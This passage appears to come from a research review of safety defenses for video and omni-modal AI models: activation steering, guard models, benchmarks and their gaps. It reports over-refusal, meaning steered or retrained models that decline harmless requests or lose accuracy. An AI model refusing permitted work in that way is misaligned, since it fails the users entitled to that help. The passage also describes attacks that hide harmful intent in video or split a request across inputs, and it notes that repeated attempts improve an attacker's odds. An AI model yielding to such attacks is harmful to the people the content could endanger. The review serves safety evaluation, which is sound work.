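The harmful clip is 2 away from the refused average and 3.6 from the answered one, so the push has length 2 and moves h from (6, 3) to (7.2, 4.6). The gate does not change the harmless clip. Without centring, that clip would have scored 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.2, and MARS would have pushed it toward refusal too.

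A weakness in the design is that the borderline clip gets a longer push than the harmful clip, even though its score is barely above zero. The formula divides by the length of s, so the size of the score cancels out and only its sign matters. The strength of the push still adapts to where the input lies in the activation space, but not to how strongly the score indicates harm.

MARS steers at a single layer, which it also chooses using text. D'Incà and colleagues score each layer on how well its refusal direction agrees with a direction from a second set of requests, how accurately the two averages sort new requests into harmful and harmless, and how far harmless requests lie on the safe side of the midpoint between the averages. They rescale the scores, add them up and take the best layer, which is layer 23 in Qwen3-VL-8B and layer 25 in InternVL3.5-8B. MARS steers only the first new token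 of the answer, because the opening largely determines the rest. Answers therefore take about as long as they do without steering.

### What MARS achieves

The table compares four recent open models before and after steering. The models were asked only to describe the images. The videos are the harmful clips from Video-SafetyBench, paired with benign-worded queries. MMMU tests models on college-level questions about images.

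| Model | Harmful images refused | Harmless images refused | Harmful video requests refused | MMMU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 14.2% → 78.5% | 0.1% → 2.2% | 28.8% → 88.2% | 50.8% → 50.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 22.9% → 51.1% | 0.1% → 0.6% | 26.2% → 78.2% | 50.8% → 38.2% |
| Molmo2-8B | 0.2% → 68.1% | 0.1% → 7.3% | 28.8% → 69.2% | 50.1% → 50.1% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 11.2% → 70.4% | 0.5% → 10.3% | 4.7% → 11.9% | 51.3% → 51.4% |

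(A breakdown by category gives Molmo2 67.8% on video instead of 69.2%.)

A direction learned from written requests can therefore make some models refuse far more harmful video requests, even though the method uses no video. This is good evidence that these models already have a refusal mechanism, but that video normally triggers it too weakly. The method only works if a model has such a mechanism. LLaVA-1.5, an older image model, refused only 33 of the 100 harmful text requests, but a direction estimated from those 33 still raised its refusals of harmful images by 28 points.

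Centring is essential. Without it, Molmo2 refused 99.2% of harmless images and InternVL3.5 refused 63.9%. Centring with eight coloured images worked nearly as well as with 128, so it needs very little data. Steering every layer at once halved InternVL3.5's accuracy on a harder version of MMMU.

Steering barely improved InternVL3.5's refusals on video, although it worked well on images. This is possibly because the average used for centring comes from still images, and InternVL3.5 may represent a series of frames differently enough to make the centring inaccurate. Computing the average from plain coloured clips instead would be a simple test. The model's activations do seem to contain the information needed to identify harmful requests, because SASA, which trains a classifier on the activations and substitutes a fixed refusal, reached 76.9% on the same requests. However, SASA refused 71.1%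 of harmless images on Gemma 3.

The steered Qwen3.5 lost a quarter of its accuracy on MMMU and nearly a third on the harder version. D'Incà and colleagues call this modest over-refusal, which seems to understate the loss. The same steered model refused only 0.6% of harmless images when asked to describe them, so testing harmless use with image descriptions alone can miss the problem. For Qwen3.5, AdaSteer, an existing text-based steering method, may be the better choice. It raised refusals of harmful video requests to 67.8%, 10 points less than MARS, but MMMU accuracy rose slightly.

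All the tests of harmless use involve still images, so it is not known how often a steered model would refuse the cinema manager or someone with a cooking video.

### What refusal phrases miss

The refusal rates for MARS come from searching answers for fixed phrases such as "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "As an AI". This method counts "That's illegal, so ask at the box office about cheap tickets" as compliance because it contains none of the phrases, and it counts "I can't tell how many people are in the frame" as a refusal. Liu and colleagues had already found this kind of search unreliable for judging safety.

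Counting refusal phrases can make steering look more effective than it is. In a separate test on harmful images with neutrally worded requests, D'Incà and colleagues also had Llama Guard, a content-screening model, rate the answers. For InternVL3.5, steering raised refusals from 16.7% to 88.3%, but it raised the share of answers rated safe only from 62.6% to 79.8%. Many of the new refusals must therefore have replaced answers that were already safe. Since refusals outnumbered safe answers after steering, at least 8% of the answers contained a refusal phrase but were rated unsafe. Either the model apologised and then helped anyway, or Llama Guard, which only read text, made mistakes.

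The video results have no such second rating. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, 37% of answers to benign-worded queries with clips were safe without being refusals, so a refusal rate of 28.8% before steering doesn't mean the other 71.2% of answers were harmful. Qwen3-VL's safety probably improved by less than its 59-point gain in refusals.

### Refusal signals that fade in the middle layers

Wang, Li and colleagues studied where in the network a model loses its tendency to refuse. They took 520 harmful text requests and presented each in 11 ways, with text, images, audio and video alone or in combination. To keep the meaning constant, they showed the original words on plain slides instead of generating pictures of the harm. In the combined versions, they put part of the request in the typed question and the rest on a slide or in speech. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B handled more than 90% of the requests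 safely when they arrived through one channel, but only about 75% when text came with an image or a video.

For each layer, they computed a refusal strength:

p = (h − μ_harmless) · v / ‖v‖²

Here v is the average hidden state of harmful text requests minus μ_harmless, the average for harmless ones. The average harmless text request scores 0 and the average harmful one scores 1. Requests through a single channel stayed above 0.9 after layer 16. Combined requests rose to about 0.95 by layer 12, then dropped sharply and recovered only to about 0.7. The researchers call this pattern mid-layer dissolution.

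They then calculated a separate v for each kind of input. For combined inputs, v pointed 30 to 43 degrees away from the text version and was 45% to 72% as long. By their calculation, the shorter length explains 88% of the variation in refusal strength, and the different direction explains about 10%. A shorter v means harmful and harmless requests lie closer together, on average, so the model separates them less clearly.

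This doesn't settle whether the model fails to recognise the harm or fails to refuse it. The two groups used to compute v differ in whether the request is harmful, so v mixes the model's recognition of harm with its tendency to refuse. Splitting a request in two may also make it harder to understand. Wang, Li and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and suggest a comparison in which every channel carries the full request. Their "videos" are slides of text, so the results may not hold for footage of people doing something harmful.

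### OmniSteer

Their remedy, OmniSteer (February 2026), starts by looking for a refusal direction that all kinds of input share. From the separate vectors v₁, v₂ and so on, a standard technique called singular value decomposition finds the direction u of length 1 that maximises

(u · v₁)² + (u · v₂)² + …

This is the single direction that best fits all the vectors at once. Adding a fixed multiple of it in layers 15 to 17 of Qwen2.5-Omni had these effects on requests that combined text and video:

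| Strength | DSR | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.02 | 88.5% | 4.4% |
| 0.05 | 86.9% | 18.8% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 53.2% |

The shared direction was hardly better than one taken from text alone, which had a DSR of 87.9% and a false refusal rate of 4.6% at the lowest strength. That agrees with MARS, where a text direction was also enough. The strength matters much more than the source of the direction, and no fixed strength gives both a very high DSR and few false refusals.

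OmniSteer trains a small neural network (an adapter) for each steered layer. The adapter uses the hidden state to set how strongly to steer for that input. Its training loss penalises harmful requests that end up too low on the refusal direction and harmless ones that end up too high, with a small added penalty for strong steering. The video model's weights stay frozen. Replacing the adapters with a fixed steering strength raised the false refusal rate on one test of image requests from 1.5% to 36.8%.

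Across three models and all input types tested, OmniSteer raised the average DSR from 69.9% to 91.2%. The false refusal rate rose from about 14% to 17%, and accuracy on OmniBench changed by at most about 2 points. On Video-SafetyBench, the DSR reached 100% for Qwen2.5-Omni, 99.9% for Baichuan-Omni-1.5 and 97.8% for MiniCPM-o-2.6.

The video scores are less convincing than they look. Wang, Li and colleagues trained the adapters on 400 requests from Video-SafetyBench and removed those requests from the test, but many of the same clips may have remained, paired with their other question. More seriously, Video-SafetyBench has no harmless requests and the other training sets contain no video, so the adapters could score well by learning to refuse any question that comes with a video. The published false refusal rates cover only text, audio and still images, so they wouldn't reveal this.

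One result suggests that the adapters don't always learn such a rule. On requests that combined text, video and audio, MiniCPM-o-2.6's DSR fell slightly with OmniSteer, from 58.4% to 54.9%. This is reassuring about false refusals, but it also means that the method failed for this model on a kind of input that was not in the training data. The other two models reached at least 99%.

### How guard models learn to screen video

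A model can screen its own answers with little extra compute. In a comparison by D'Incà and colleagues, ECSO, which works this way, raised refusals on Video-SafetyBench by only 3 to 18 points. ECSO leaves out the visual input during the check, so it can't detect harm that appears only in the visuals. A guard model, by contrast, can take the video as input.

*OMNIGUARD* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) retrained Qwen2.5-Omni as a guard model in two sizes, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The 210,000 training examples cover text, images, videos, audio, and images with text. Each is labelled safe or unsafe, and the unsafe ones also list the policy categories they violate. Larger models were given the content and its correct label, and wrote a critique explaining the label. OmniGuard learned to produce the label, the categories and the critique.

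Adding critiques to the labels raised the average F1 score on videos without text only slightly, from 79.8% to 81.4%. The critiques helped more on Video-SafetyBench, which pairs videos with questions, a combination missing from the training data. On that benchmark, the model trained on labels alone did worse than the original Qwen2.5-Omni, but the one trained with critiques did better than the original. Explaining why something is harmful may teach a model more about combining a clip and a question than labels do.

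GuardReasoner-Omni (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. It judges the user's request and another model's response separately. The researchers first train it with supervised fine-tuning on 181,000 examples whose reasoning comes from larger models. They then have it answer each example several times and keep those it gets right only some of the time. They use these for reinforcement learning with group relative policy optimization, the method that VideoSafety-R1 also uses.

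The reward is 0.5 for each correct verdict, so 1 if both are right, and 0 if the format is wrong. A penalty for length applies only when both verdicts are right:

penalty = β · tanh( (L − L_target) / L_target )

for a response of L tokens that exceeds the target length. With invented values of β = 0.2 and a target of 200 tokens, a correct response of 300 tokens would lose 0.2 × tanh(0.5) = 0.09 and score 0.91. A response with one wrong verdict scores 0.5 at any length. The model therefore has a reason to be brief on easy cases but none to cut its reasoning short on hard ones.

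### Detection and false alarms

Guard models usually report an F1 score, which combines missed harm and false alarms in one number:

F1 = 2 · TP / (2 · TP + FP + FN)

F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of harmful items the guard flags, FP the number of harmless items it flags, and FN the number of harmful items it misses. On SafeSora, a test with AI-generated videos, OmniGuard-7B had an F1 of 71.8% and an accuracy of 86.1%, compared with 49.9% and 82.2% for GPT-4o.

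Zhu, Wen and colleagues don't give false alarm rates in their main results, but we can estimate them for SafeSora from each model's F1 score, its accuracy and the share of videos that are harmful. That share must be about a quarter for the models' published scores to be consistent with each other.

| Model | Harmful videos flagged | Harmless videos flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OmniGuard-7B | about 69% | about 8% |
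| Qwen3-VL-235B | about 59% | about 7% |
| GPT-4o | about 35% | about 1–2% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, before retraining | nearly all | about 39% |

After training, OmniGuard flags far fewer harmless videos than the model it started from, but it misses about three harmful videos in ten. Its false alarm rate of 8% is still high when most uploads are harmless. If one upload in a hundred is harmful, then among 10,000 uploads the guard would flag about 70 of the 100 harmful ones and about 800 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so more than nine flags in ten would be wrong. That may be acceptable if a flag sends the video to a person or a slower model for a second look, but hardly if it blocks the user.

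On SafeWatch-Bench, the other video test, OmniGuard's reported F1 was above 90% in both sizes. These scores deserve some caution because the figures for the 3-billion-parameter version are inconsistent. The paper reports an accuracy of 82.0% and an F1 of 92.3%, but F1 can be at most 90.1% at that accuracy if both are calculated from the same verdicts.

GuardReasoner-Omni's results vary widely between tests. The table shows F1 scores for the 7-billion-parameter version and for GuardReasoner-VL, an earlier guard model for text and images that receives video as frames.

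| Test | Input | GuardReasoner-VL 7B | GuardReasoner-Omni 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| XD-Violence | Video | 86.3% | 95.9% |
| UCF-Crime | Video | 76.1% | 89.9% |
| FVC | Video | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| SafeSora | Video and text | 43.2% | 57.9% |
| VA-SafetyBench | Video and text | 79.5% | 91.4% |

The training data includes material from XD-Violence, UCF-Crime and SafeSora, so FVC and VA-SafetyBench are better tests of how the model handles new material. Its accuracy on FVC was 57.4%, not far above the 50% expected from random guessing. SafeWatch, a guard model built specifically for video, reached 79.8%.

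VA-SafetyBench contains only harmful requests, so false positives are impossible and an F1 of 91.4% means that the guard flagged about 84% of the requests. This is a respectable result for queries whose words are mostly benign. The best retraining and prompting methods still did better, bringing the ASR of Qwen2-VL-7B on the same set below 1%.

The tests of response checking cover text, images and audio but not video. This is an important gap for a video model, because a guard that checks responses is the last chance to stop a harmful one.

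### The cost of a second model

A guard model also has to process the frames. If it is about as large as the video model, screening roughly doubles the computation needed to read the input. If the video model is a commercial one many times larger than the guard, the extra computation is relatively small. A guard that writes out its reasoning takes longer, which Zhu, Wen and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. The user has to wait for the guard's verdict unless the two models run in parallel.

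OmniGuard may avoid part of this delay. The paper lists the verdict before the critique. If the model writes them in that order, the software can act on the verdict and skip the critique, though the critique then can't have improved that particular verdict. GuardReasoner-Omni has to finish its reasoning before it gives a verdict, so the length penalty is useful.

### What each kind of safeguard catches

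A guard that checks a video model's answers can block harmful ones whether the model misread the clip, recognised the harm but failed to refuse, or apologised and then answered in full. The same guard can also screen several models. When the rules change, a developer can retrain the guard and leave the models as they are.

A guard can also flag harmful footage when the user's request is harmless. If the video model's summary of a recording leaves out an assault, a guard trained on violent footage might still flag the recording. But like the video model, the guard works from sampled frames, so it can also miss a brief event.

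Refusal training works better than these safeguards when the purpose of a request matters. A guard that checks only the clip gives the same result whether a cinema manager or a would-be intruder uploads it. Even a guard that also checks the question can usually only pass or block the request, while a well-trained video model can decline and suggest a legal alternative. Refusals are also trained into the weights, so they come with an open model even when someone runs it without the developer's prompt, steering or guard.

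Adding a guard to a safety-trained video model should help, but how much depends on whether the two fail on the same requests. Suppose the model gives harmful answers to 10% of harmful requests and the guard misses 16% of them. If the failures are unrelated, 1.6% of harmful requests get past both. If the guard misses every request that the model gets wrong, 10% still do. OmniGuard is a retrained Qwen2.5-Omni, so it may well misread the same clips as a video model from the same family. A guard built on a different model would probably add more protection.

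## Weaknesses that remain after alignment

SEA, V-DEAL's prompt and OmniSteer each brought the attack success rate (ASR) below 1% for at least one model. A defense with such a score can still fail on requests its test left out. Zhang and colleagues caution about their own results that an ASR of 0% is not a claim of absolute safety beyond the setting they tested.

### Which conditions the defenses have faced

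The table shows how fully published tests of six defenses cover five conditions. "Not tested" means the main experiments do not include that condition. "Ability only" means researchers checked how well the trained model answers ordinary questions about such videos, but did not measure safety or false refusals on them. Entries marked "unconfirmed" still need checking.

| Defense | Benign-worded queries | Harmless requests with video | Long clips | Sound | Adaptive attackers |
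|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeVid | Partly | Ability only | Not reported | Not tested | Not tested |
| SEA | Tested | Ability only | Ability only | Separate audio model | Not tested |
| VideoSafety-R1 | Partly | Tested | Up to 6 minutes | Not tested | Not tested |
| V-DEAL's prompt | Tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| MARS | Tested | Not tested | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
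| OmniSteer | Tested | Not tested | Unconfirmed | Tested | Unconfirmed |

SafeVid and VideoSafety-R1 have been only partly tested on queries with benign wording. SafeVid's harder questions disguise the harmful aim but probably still contain it, and VideoSafety-R1's closest test places the harmful content in on-screen text.

Harmful footage still makes failures more likely after training. In the first version of their paper, from May 2025, Sun and colleagues report that the trained VideoLLaMA3-2B failed on 2.4% of harmful queries paired with harmless clips and 10.5% of harmful queries paired with harmful clips. The two sets contain different queries, but the untrained model handled both about equally well without video, with defense success rates of 88.4% and 89.3%. The queries are therefore unlikely to explain the fourfold difference.

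Of the six defenses, only VideoSafety-R1 has a published false refusal rate for requests with video. This rate matters a great deal when most users are honest. Suppose VideoLLaMA3-2B receives 1,000 requests with clips, of which 10 are harmful. At the published rates, the model would give about 8 harmful answers and wrongly decline about 7 harmless requests before safety training. After training, it would give about 1 harmful answer and wrongly decline about 133 harmless requests. This increase is avoidable, since the false refusal rates of the two Qwen models fell slightly with the same training.

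Tests on long videos are almost as scarce. The generated clips in SEA's safety test last five seconds. Lu and colleagues also tested the model on the long videos in VideoMME, a test of video understanding. Its accuracy was 45.4% before fine-tuning, 45.3% after fine-tuning and 44.8% after preference training. The model can therefore still answer questions about long videos, but VideoMME doesn't test whether it refuses harmful ones.

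A more basic problem is that neither V-DEAL's prompt nor any other can recover what happens between sampled frames. At eight frames per clip, the frames from an hour-long recording would be about seven and a half minutes apart.

A video's composition affects refusals, as does its length. Kang and colleagues found in 2026 that refusals weaken when a video combines several clips, although the effect is very small in some models.

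### Attackers who adapt

An adaptive attacker studies a defense, or tries many requests, and keeps whatever works. The tests of SafeVid, SEA, VideoSafety-R1 and V-DEAL's prompt use fixed lists of requests, so they measure how often a single prepared attempt succeeds.

A low attack success rate per attempt gives limited protection against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts aren't independent. A model that refuses a request once will often refuse similar ones, which lowers this probability, but an attacker who learns from each refusal can raise it.

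SafeVid comes closest to such a test. Wang and colleagues had people trained in adversarial prompting rewrite all 1,380 of its standard test questions. The rewriters started from those questions, not from the trained model's refusals, so they could not learn what the new training had missed. Existing jailbreaks from the harder set of VLBreakBench still worked fairly often after the training.

A proper test would give a team access to the defended model and a fixed number of attempts, and report how the success rate grows over those attempts. To test V-DEAL's prompt, the team should also be given its text, since anybody can read it in the paper.

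### Sound

People usually upload videos with sound, but most tests of the defenses leave it out. Lu and colleagues' only test of SEA on sound used a separate model, Qwen2-Audio, which takes speech and text but no video. Its average attack success rate fell from 20.2% to 2.3% after fine-tuning on SEA's embeddings, or to 4.9% when they used preference training instead.

Text-only training helped much less, lowering the average ASR to 11.9% with fine-tuning and 16.4% with preference pairs. For requests that combined text with noisy speech, preference training on text raised the ASR slightly, from 34.3% to 35.6%. Refusals learned from text evidently don't always extend to speech, even though speech carries the same words.

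SEA's fine-tuning also lowered this model's scores on all four parts of AIR-Bench, a test of audio understanding. The speech score, for example, fell from 5.47 to 4.87. Preference training left the scores almost unchanged, which supports Lu and colleagues' recommendation of it more strongly than the video results do.

### How Omni-SafetyBench combines inputs

*Omni-SafetyBench* tests omni-modal models, which accept text, images, video and sound. Its 972 harmful requests come from five earlier datasets and cover eight kinds of harm, including fraud, hate speech and malware. The researchers presented each request in 24 ways, making 23,328 cases.

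| Input | Combinations | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Text, image, video or audio alone | 4 | 3,888 |
| Text with an image, a video or audio | 8 | 7,776 |
| Text with an image and audio | 6 | 5,832 |
| Text with a video and audio | 6 | 5,832 |

A request for help sneaking into a cinema can be given to a model in several forms. In one version, the user types the whole request. In another, a generated clip shows someone sneaking in, a voice names the activity, and the typed question refers to the video and audio. Other versions show text on screen or add noise to the speech. Because the aim stays the same, differences in the model's responses should mainly reflect the form of the input.

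This only works if the clips show what was requested. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o checked the generated clips, and 73.5% of the first attempts passed both checks. The researchers regenerated the rest, and people decided the 61 cases that remained in doubt. The most common fault in the failed images and clips was a missing object.

The benchmark's audio is computer-generated speech that repeats the harmful phrase already in the video, so it doesn't cover harm that arises only when sound and picture are combined. For example, a clip might show an ordinary cinema corridor while a voice mentions that the staff leave at nine. Neither is worrying by itself, but together they could help an intruder. A model could do well on all 24 combinations and still miss this kind of harm.

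### Measuring comprehension and consistency

A model may give a harmless answer only because it misunderstood the input. To account for this, the researchers first ask the model to describe its input, as a separate, harmless question. Five judge models compare the description with the original text and vote on whether the model understood. They also vote on whether its answer to the actual request was harmful and whether it refused. People decide cases where the vote is three to two. In a sample of 500 answers, the judges' majority vote on harmfulness matched human labels 89.6% of the time.

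The conditional attack success rate (C-ASR) counts only requests that the model understood:

C-ASR = understood requests with harmful answers / all understood requests

Suppose a model understands 60 of 100 requests, answers 24 of those harmfully and refuses 30. If it gives no harmful answers to the other 40, its attack success rate (ASR) is 24%, but its conditional ASR (C-ASR), which counts only the requests it understands, is 24/60 = 40%. Its conditional refusal rate (C-RR) is 30/60 = 50%.

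This correction is useful, but like V-DEAL's check of recognition, it assumes that a model notices the same things in a clip when answering a request as when describing the clip. If the model doesn't, the measure counts a failure of recognition as a failure of safety.

The two rates combine into a single score:

Safety-score = (1 − C-ASR) · (1 + 0.5 · C-RR) / 1.5

The model in the example scores 0.6 × 1.25 / 1.5 = 0.50. A model that refuses everything scores 1, while one that always gives safe and useful answers without refusing scores only 0.67. The benchmark contains no harmless requests, so it can't penalise a model for refusing them, and a high score doesn't show that a model is fit for use.

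Consistency depends on σ, the standard deviation of a model's 24 Safety-scores:

consistency = e^(−5σ)

A standard deviation of 0.05 gives a consistency of 0.78, and 0.10 gives 0.61. Low consistency is a sign that users can get around refusals by changing the form of a request. But a model can have high consistency because it is equally unsafe across all forms. Unified-IO2, an open model, has the highest consistency of the 11 models tested (0.83) and the lowest average Safety-score (0.30).

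### Results for video with sound

The table gives the C-ASR for seven of the 11 models. Newer models have since appeared.

| Model | One input type | Text plus one other | Text, visuals and sound | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.3% | 9.3% | 11.3% | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.8% | 19.8% | 27.5% | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.9% | 20.5% | 28.8% | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 11.2% | 21.5% | 24.2% | 0.62 |
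| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 18.4% | 28.8% | 33.5% | 0.72 |
| VITA-1.5 | 5.1% | 36.8% | 36.6% | 0.42 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 17.6% | 47.3% | 60.2% | 0.45 |

Gemini 3 Pro gave harmful answers more than twice as often as its predecessor when requests combined text, visuals and sound, although the two models did about equally well when requests used only one of these. A newer model is therefore not necessarily safer on combined inputs, and good scores on single-input tests may not reveal the problem.

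Averaged over all 11 models, the C-ASR rose from 16% with one input type to 31% with two and 37% with three, so most of the increase came with the second type. Refusals also rose slightly between two and three types, from 46% to 48%, so the extra harmful answers mostly replaced safe answers that weren't refusals. Perhaps hearing the harmful phrase as well as seeing it made the request clearer, which would produce more refusals in some cases and more usable harmful answers in others.

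The last group of combinations mixes still images with video, and the published averages don't separate the two. Seven models had their lowest Safety-score in this group, but for six of them the worst combination contained a still image. The exception was Baichuan-Omni-1.5, which had a C-ASR of 56.7% on clips with written words and noisy speech. This is the paper's only separate result for video with sound.

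Gemini 3 Pro's lowest score on any of the 24 combinations was 0.60, so it scored at least that on every kind of video with sound. The lowest scores for Qwen3-Omni and Gemini 2.5 Pro were 0.52 and 0.71. The results show that adding sound to visuals is risky for most of these models, but they don't show that video with sound is riskier than still images with sound.

Gemini 3 Pro's published Safety-score for text, visuals and sound also seems too high. The paper gives 0.75, but the C-ASR of 27.5% and C-RR of 63.5% it reports for the model produce about 0.64. Averaging over 12 combinations could explain at most 0.08 of the gap. Recalculated in the same way, the model's overall score would drop from 0.78 to about 0.69, roughly equal to Qwen3-Omni's.

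### Defenses tried on several kinds of input

The researchers also tried seven defenses on MiniCPM-o-2.6, one of the less safe models. Three work while the model runs. ECSO checks the model's answer and asks for a safer one if the answer looks harmful. CoCA compares the model's word probabilities with and without a safety prompt, and ShiftDC uses the difference between the model's activations for multimodal and text-only inputs. The other four are safety datasets for further training. HH-Harmless and PKU-SafeRLHF contain only text, while VLGuard and SPA-VL pair images with text.

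The table shows the C-ASR on four kinds of input. The images show written words, and none of the trials used video.

| Defense | Text | Text and image | Text and speech | Text, image and speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 62.3% | 49.8% | 61.3% |
| ECSO | 15.6% | 33.5% | 35.7% | 34.2% |
| CoCA | 7.2% | 42.6% | 42.1% | 50.2% |
| ShiftDC | 15.6% | 39.5% | 45.4% | 53.3% |
| HH-Harmless | 5.7% | 40.5% | 26.8% | 40.1% |
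| PKU-SafeRLHF | 7.8% | 50.4% | 36.5% | 51.8% |
| VLGuard | 5.6% | 13.6% | 16.9% | 25.2% |
| SPA-VL | 5.7% | 15.6% | 16.9% | 20.1% |

According to the paper, run-time methods can't fundamentally change a model's understanding of safety and do worse than training. The second claim holds for training on images with text, but ECSO, a run-time method that needs no training data, did better than text-only training on both kinds of input that included an image.

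The researchers compare gains from different starting points by calculating how much of the gap to a perfect Safety-score of 1 each defense closes. VLGuard raised the score for text with images from 0.29 to 0.78, closing 69% of the gap. It closed 57% for speech and 51% for images with speech. The paper describes this as a substantial drop outside the type of input in the training data, but the gains are also a sign of considerable transfer, since VLGuard contains no sound.

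These gains may partly reflect excessive caution. VLGuard made some other models refuse nearly everything, and the trial did not measure false refusals. Accuracy on OmniBench fell only from 44.8% to 43.7%, so the model does not refuse every request, but it could still decline most questions on sensitive subjects.

Missing types of input in the training data do not appear to be the whole problem. The researchers converted HH-Harmless and VLGuard into text, text with images, text with speech, and all three together, then trained a separate copy of the model on each version. Copies trained on the same type of input as the test did only slightly better than those trained on the original data, and the gains were smallest for images with speech.

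This suggests that mismatched generalization is not the whole problem. In SEA, by contrast, replacing text with embeddings made a large difference. The two experiments used different models, data and tests, so either result may be specific to its setting. Repeating the conversion with video would show which result holds for video.

### Developers' own results for video

Almost all the evidence on video safety comes from researchers outside the companies that build the models. *Omni-SafetyBench* is a partial exception, because several of its researchers work at Alibaba's Tongyi Lab and it tests Alibaba's Qwen models. One of its five judges, Qwen-Max, is also an Alibaba model, and another, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is among the models tested. The judges decide by majority vote, which limits the influence of either one.

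The best source for current commercial models would be the model cards or system cards in which developers describe a new model and its safety tests. It is unconfirmed whether the 2026 cards from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba give separate safety results for video input. The research papers can't settle this, since the companies may have run or published tests that the papers don't cover. Scores from 2025 models also can't substitute for results on current models.

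Models can score well on safety for text or still images and worse for video, so an overall safety score or an image score would not be enough. The most useful measure would compare results on the same harmful queries with and without video. A second would cover queries with benign wording, where the model has to recognize the harm in the video.

The card should report a false refusal rate beside both figures, ideally with separate rates for harmless and harmful clips. It should also give the clip length, the number of frames and whether the model received the audio. It should state whether a guard model was active during the test, because a company that pays to use the model through an API may not get the same protection as users of the developer's own app.
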